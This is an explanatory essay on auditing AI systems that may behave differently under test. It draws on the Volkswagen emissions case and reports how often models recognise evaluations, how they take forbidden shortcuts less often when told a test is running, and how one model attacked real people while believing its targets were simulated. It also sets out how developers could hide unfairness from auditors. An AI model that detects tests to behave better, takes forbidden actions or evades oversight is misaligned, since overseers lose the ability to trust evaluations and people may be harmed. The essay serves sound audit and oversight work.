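From 2009 to 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests. During a test, the software switched the car to a low-emission mode. On the road, it allowed far more nitrogen oxide pollution. The laboratories' instruments worked and their staff followed the procedure, but they measured emissions in a mode the cars didn't use in normal driving.

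The International Council on Clean Transportation hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars with portable equipment on ordinary roads. In 2014 the engineers reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both cars had met the limit in the California regulator's laboratory. The third car, a BMW, stayed within the limit on most routes, which made it difficult to attribute the Volkswagens' results to the equipment or the roads.

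The discrepancy didn't prove cheating, because hills and hard acceleration also raise emissions. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested them again and found they still polluted too much. The regulators then refused to approve the 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted what the software did. The Environmental Protection Agency said that about 482,000 cars in the United States were affected and that they emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

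Since September 2017, new types of car in the EU have had to pass a road test with portable equipment as well as the laboratory test. The route mixes town, country and motorway driving without a fixed sequence of speeds. At first the rules allowed a car to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, or 168 milligrams per kilometre for a diesel with a limit of 80. The EU later reduced this allowance.

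A road test before approval still gives little evidence about the cars that customers later buy. Since September 2020, EU law has therefore required national authorities to check vehicles already on the market and to run at least one test for every 40,000 new vehicles registered the previous year. The European Commission can also run its own checks and impose fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle.

### Why an auditor may meet a different AI system

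Volkswagen's managers and engineers chose to make cars behave differently during tests, and an AI developer could make the same choice about its system. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the milder example of smartphones with software that boosts their performance during common benchmarks. Such a choice usually leaves traces that investigators can look for in code, internal messages and employees' memories.

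A system can also change after the audit. Kovařík and colleagues recount that HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing and rejected them after a later software update. AI developers update their systems constantly, mostly for ordinary reasons. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, released three months apart, whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The share of correct answers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. GPT-4 had gone from calling almost every number prime to calling almost every number composite. Neither version could really recognise primes, but anyone who used the old results to predict the new version's answers would have been badly wrong.

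*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that changes to a model, its surrounding software or its users' behaviour can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that each finding state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. An auditor of a chatbot might list the model version, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and the filters on its answers. But if every small correction to those instructions required a full new audit, developers might put off safety repairs, so a smaller repeat test would be a reasonable compromise for minor changes.

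Finally, the model itself may detect a test and behave differently, even if no one at the company planned it. Kovařík and colleagues describe this happening in a much simpler system. Researchers evolving digital organisms wanted to prevent them from copying themselves quickly, so they checked the rate of copying in certain test episodes. The organisms evolved to copy themselves quickly in every episode except those.

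| Why the auditor gets different behaviour | Most useful check |
|---|---|
| The developer gives the auditor a different system | Queries through ordinary accounts, and users' own records |
| The system changed after the audit | Repeated tests of the public service |
| The model recognises a test | Cases from real use, and experiments that vary the signs of a test |

### How often models recognise tests

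The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. In one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) in 96% of cases. A Chinese news article on the findings, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), also gives this figure.

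Anthropic's own figure for the same model is 43%, but it measures something else. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice it made. Anthropic's figures for three earlier models were 32%, 35% and 36%.

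A model that considers whether it is in a test may still behave as it would have otherwise. Anthropic asks this of Claude in the document describing its intended character, which says that Claude may mention the suspicion but that it is prudent to act as if the consequences may be real. Even the 43% figure doesn't show how much behaviour changed, or in which direction. cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of either.

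An auditor could estimate the effect by comparing cases in which the model mentioned a test with cases in which it didn't, but the estimate would be imprecise if the model mentioned a test as often as 96% of the time. Only 40 of 1,000 cases would then be in the second group. If the model failed in 5% of those, the auditor would have two failures and a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. Those 40 cases would probably also be the most realistic, so they might differ from the rest in difficulty.

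### What happens when researchers tell a model it is being tested

An experiment avoids this problem, because the researcher can run the same case with and without a sign that it is a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports such an experiment at OpenAI, on AI agents that must decide how to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. Telling the agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference to their success rate. Telling them the purpose of the evaluation changed the rate substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was wrong.

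Hsu and Arnesen also compared the evaluations with similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the evaluations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often wrongly stated what the test was about. An auditor who assumed that models always behave better in tests would have misjudged all six.

A small experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 points the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. That fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial environment, and peralice calls the work tentative.

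The two results may be compatible. The added sentence announced a test and said that it measured behaviour, and Hsu and Arnesen found that information about the purpose was what mattered. The models and tasks also differed, so an auditor would have to repeat such an experiment for each system it audits.

Developers sometimes dismiss a model's bad behaviour in a test on the grounds that it knew the situation wasn't real. AISI's investigation of a security incident in July 2026 gives good reason to reject this argument. During a test of its hacking abilities, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where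 it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Good behaviour is weaker evidence if it depends on recognising the test. Kovařík and colleagues illustrate this with a company that thinks there is a 50% chance that its new coding assistant is faulty. A faulty assistant would write insecure code 1% of the time. If the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in use, 1,000 clean tests reduce the chance that it is faulty to below one in 20,000. But if a faulty assistant would recognise every test and always write secure code in tests, clean results are equally likely whether or not the assistant is faulty, so the chance stays at 50%.

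Most real systems would fall somewhere in between. If a faulty assistant recognises a share $r$ of the tests and behaves well in those, its chance of a clean result is

$$L=\bigl(1-0.01(1-r)\bigr)^{1000},$$

and the chance that the assistant is faulty after a clean result is $L/(1+L)$.

| Share of tests recognised | Chance the assistant is faulty after 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 23,000 |
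| 50% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 27% |
| 99% | 48% |
| 100% | 50% |

A thousand tests that find no fault are still convincing if the assistant recognises half of them as tests, because the other 500 provide plenty of evidence. If it recognises 90%, only 100 informative tests remain, and those can easily miss a fault that occurs in 1% of cases.

### Queries through ordinary accounts

Sending questions from ordinary user accounts makes it much harder for the developer to give the auditor special treatment. The auditor can also test whether the declared audit account gets different answers by randomly assigning each case to that account or to an ordinary one. Random assignment should make the two sets of cases about equally hard. If the failure rate is 1% in the declared account and 3% in the ordinary ones, the auditor needs about 770 cases in each set for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at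 the usual 5% significance level.

Testing through ordinary accounts does not help if the questions themselves look like a test. A chatbot may detect an artificial scenario whoever sends it, and both channels would then give the same misleadingly good result. A new account also lacks the history that some systems use to personalise answers, so the auditor learns mainly what new users get.

Some systems have no ordinary accounts for an auditor to open. To test a bank's lending model as a customer would use it, the auditor would need applicants with plausible incomes and credit records. Inventing these applicants could be illegal without specific permission, and a company's terms of service may forbid even harmless automated queries. A regulator would need clear legal authority for such tests, with limits on how much of other people's time they may waste.

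### Sampling real answers from the logs

Usage logs are the best source of test cases that neither the developer nor the model could have recognised as tests, because the questions came from real users and the system answered them before the auditor drew its sample. If the logs are complete and unaltered, a random sample from them estimates how the system treated its users during the period they cover, even if the system answers auditors quite differently.

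However, the developer keeps the logs. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* cites Social Science One, a project in which Facebook shared data with academics. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed that the data didn't match a report Facebook had published. The data turned out to omit about half of Facebook's American users. The company apologised and called this an error, but the omission affected research whatever its cause.

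An auditor can check for missing records by sending questions through ordinary accounts and later looking for them in the logs. If 5% of records are missing at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 60 such questions will be missing from the logs. This check works less well if someone has deleted only the worst answers, because most of the auditor's questions will have received good ones. User complaints are more useful in that case, because the auditor can ask for the record of each conversation that a user complained about.

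The developer could also publish a digest of each day's logs, a short code that would reveal any later change to them. The developer would then have to decide what to record before knowing which days or conversations the auditor would examine. It could still leave records out on the day itself, so the auditor would also need the other checks.

Privacy is a serious obstacle because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. Software could remove names before an auditor reads the sampled conversations on the developer's premises, but it may also delete details the auditor needs for grading. The logs also don't show what happened afterwards, and they may lack relevant facts. For example, a conversation about a child's medicine may look fine to a grader who doesn't know that the child weighed 12 kilos.

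### Comparing the auditor's answers with users' answers

Users who agree to share their conversations can give the auditor verification cases. Chatbots vary their answers, so one mismatch proves little. The auditor has to compare how often each kind of answer occurs among users and in the official channel. Suppose 20 users asked how to combine two medicines and 12 got risky advice, while the official channel gave such advice once in 20 attempts. If both channels behaved the same way, a difference this large would occur only about once in 2,300 comparisons.

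If users received different answers than the auditor did, the reason may be that they asked before an update, wrote in another language or had longer conversations. The auditor should try to reproduce these circumstances before accusing the developer. People who volunteer their conversations are also not a random sample, so their conversations can reveal a discrepancy but may be misleading about how common it is.

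### What prior knowledge can reveal

Sometimes an auditor doesn't have the answers users received but does know the correct ones. For example, a regulator might have records showing which past borrowers repaid. A developer that alters its answers to look fair will usually make some of them wrong, and the auditor may notice that the system has become implausibly inaccurate. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, by Jade Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, studies how well this works.

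One audit method assumes that the developer receives all the audit queries at once, recognises them and can change any answer. The auditor first checks whether two groups receive favourable decisions at different rates. It then counts the answers that disagree with its own records, and suspects tampering if there are more than a good model should produce.

In a hypothetical audit of a lender, the auditor has records of 1,000 borrowers, 500 from each of two groups. The lender's model makes errors on 150 of them, and the auditor will suspect tampering if it makes more than 170. To hide an 8-point gap in approval rates, the lender has to change 40 refusals in the less favoured group to approvals.

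| Which refusals the lender changes | Errors afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 that were correct | 190 | Detected |
| 20 that were correct and 20 that were wrong | 150 | Not detected |
| 40 that were wrong | 110 | Not detected |

A lender that knows nothing about the auditor's records would do best to change the decisions its model is least sure about, which could give results like those in the middle row. A lender that has the records can produce the results in the bottom row, if it wrongly refused at least 40 people in that group. The altered answers then look both fairer and more accurate than the real ones.

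This is the idea behind the paper's impossibility result. Let $\mathcal F$ be all the models that treat the groups equally by the auditor's measure, and $\mathcal H_a$ all those that the auditor would consider plausible. The developer passes both checks if its answers come from a model in

$$\mathcal F\cap\mathcal H_a.$$

A developer that knows $\mathcal H_a$ exactly can always choose such a model if one exists. If none existed, the auditor could conclude that the system was unfair without querying it. Using a public dataset as prior knowledge therefore does not protect the audit, though a private dataset may.

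Even private records help only sometimes. If both groups have the same repayment rate in the records, equalizing approval rates may not make the answers less accurate, so the auditor may have nothing to detect. Detection is easier when repayment rates differ, because a model with equal approval rates must then make extra errors.

The researchers also prove that if the records do show a gap, and every set of answers within the auditor's error limit is equally likely, the chance of detecting the best alteration approaches certainty as the number of cases grows. In practice, these sets of answers are not equally likely, because real models are prone to errors on the same cases, and a developer can hide its changes among those cases.

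The experiments confirm that this matters. The researchers trained two kinds of model on census data to predict whether people in Minnesota had jobs, and compared the results for white people with those for everyone else. They also trained a small image model to predict features of celebrity photographs, such as whether the person was smiling, and compared the results for men and women. They altered the answers using four existing methods for making a model fairer, applied only to the audit set.

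The developer could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, usually the entire original gap. The researchers then varied the number of audit cases from 100 to 5,000 and based the error limit on the best accuracy they could reach when training models for the same task. In one of the four settings, predicting smiles, the gap that a developer could hide shrank to zero as the number of cases grew. Good models make nearly the same predictions about smiles, so the auditor could set a tight limit. In the other three settings, the developer could still hide some of the gap in the largest audits. Prior knowledge of this kind is therefore most useful for easy tasks with clear answers, and few of the decisions that regulators worry about most are like that.

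### Testing for a changed model

An auditor can check whether a service has changed since the audit by sending it the same questions again. During the audit, the auditor collects, say, ten answers to each of 50 questions. A month later, the auditor collects ten more answers to each question through ordinary accounts and calculates how much the two sets differ, for example with the maximum mean discrepancy described earlier. The auditor then pools the old and new answers to each question, splits them at random into two sets and recalculates the difference, repeating the split and calculation 1,000 times. If the original difference is larger than 95% of the differences from the random splits, the service has probably changed.

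Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin used such a test in 2024 on services that offered Meta's Llama models over the internet. Meta had published the models' weights, so the researchers could run the originals themselves. With an average of ten answers per question, the test typically had about a 77% chance of detecting the kinds of change they tried. Of 31 services, 11 gave answers with a different distribution from the original's. Customers of those services were not getting quite the model that Meta had published, though the cause may have been innocent, such as compressing the model to save money.

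If the weights are secret, the auditor can't run the model independently and can only compare the service's current answers with those collected during the audit. The auditor can then learn whether the service has changed since the audit, but not whether the audited version was the one users were getting at the time.

Frequent checks need a stricter threshold. An auditor who tests every day at the 5% level should expect about 18 false alarms a year from a service that never changes. The auditor can adapt the betting method for adaptive searches, because its guarantee holds however often the auditor looks. Even a correct alarm shows only that some answers have changed, perhaps for the better, so it justifies testing for safety again but is not a finding against the developer. The checks will miss a change that affects only topics outside the 50 questions.

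### Proving which model answered

Cryptography could in principle remove this guesswork. The developer would publish a digest of the audited model's weights, then send a proof with each answer showing that a model matching the digest produced that answer from the question asked. The proof wouldn't reveal the weights, and anyone could check it with ordinary software.

The developer has to supply such proofs with users' answers as well as the auditor's. If only the auditor received them, the developer could run the audited model for the auditor and a different one for everyone else. The digest also has to cover the developer's standing instructions and any filters, since changing these can alter a chatbot's behaviour a great deal even if its weights stay the same.

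The computing time needed for proofs is the main obstacle for large models. zkLLM, a method published in 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model. That might be acceptable for a loan decision but not for millions of chatbot conversations a day. The developer could instead commit to each answer when giving it and produce proofs only for a random sample that the auditor chooses afterwards. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* describes the existing proposals for proving fairness as more intrusive and technically restrictive than queries, and says they have not yet been adopted. The protected chips used for hidden tests can provide faster evidence of which program is running, if people trust the chips' manufacturers.

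A proof that the audited and deployed systems use the same weights cannot rule out a model that recognises tests, because those weights may behave differently in a test than in use.

### What access to weights and code adds

An inspector with access to the developer's code can look for rules that treat certain accounts differently, and can compare a hash of the model on the public servers with a hash of the audited model. These checks provide direct evidence about the developer's choices. But nobody can determine how a model will behave by reading its billions of weights, and an inspector who sees only the files the company selects may miss the relevant one.

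In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much deeper access helps an audit compared with more queries or more computing power. For each of three audit tasks, they trained small neural networks, called probes, to perform the audit. They varied the number of queries, the probe's size, and whether the probe received only the system's answers or also the system's confidence scores and internal activity.

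One study trained 1,650 small models on synthetic data and used them to estimate the gap between two groups. For all but the smallest probes, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while deeper access reduced it by only 1 to 3. The gap is a difference between average outputs, so an auditor who can collect enough outputs has little need to look inside the model.

Detection of altered answers depended most on how much of the model a probe could see. Goyal and colleagues took 1,500 small models and replaced some of each model's answers with its opposite answer to a similar case. They scored each probe by the probability that it would rate a random altered answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Probes that saw only the yes-or-no answers scored about 0.50, no better than chance, however many queries they had. On average, seeing the model's confidence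 scores added 0.08, its last internal layer a further 0.06 and its first internal layer another 0.05, for a total of about 0.7. A probe with that score is far too unreliable to support an accusation about any single answer.

An auditor may still be able to catch altered answers from outputs alone. These probes didn't know the right answers or what the system had told anyone else, but an auditor with verification cases or private records has that information. An auditor who wanted to examine internal activity would also have to get it from the developer. Goyal and colleagues think faking many layers consistently is harder than changing one answer, but checking this would take a capable probe and many samples.

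Their third task was to detect lies in replies from four large language models. With 100 transcripts and one internal layer, the probes scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 they reached with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, they scored 0.98, and further layers added very little. But probes with full access and the most data scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and averaged only 0.67 on other kinds, and more transcripts sometimes made them worse. An auditor who has validated a lie detector on one kind of lie shouldn't assume that it works on another.

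These results suggest that a regulator should spend its effort on getting more queries if it wants to measure a gap between groups and trusts the answers, but that it needs independent records or access to the system's internals if it doubts them.

Developers still largely decide what access outside investigators get. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and in January 2026 they judged that neither of the top two levels was yet feasible.

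### The European Commission's powers

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many different tasks, since 2 August 2026. It may evaluate a model if the company's documents are not enough to judge whether the company complies, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or order the company to withdraw it from the market.

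This is much stronger than black-box access, but the Commission has to state its purpose, its reasons and a deadline in its request, so the company knows who is testing the model and roughly why. The power also concerns the model, while the public uses products that add instructions, filters and tools to it. If the Commission tested only through this access, it could miss how the system behaves in public use, as the laboratories that tested Volkswagen's cars missed how much they polluted on the road.

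EU product law also lets the national authorities that supervise AI products obtain samples under a cover identity, and the AI Act allows them to do so remotely, which seems to fit a chatbot account well. For high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, they can also demand the source code, but only if it is necessary and other ways of checking have proved insufficient. Using an ordinary account requires no such justification, so an authority could start with covert queries and use any unexplained difference from the official answers as its reason for demanding the code.
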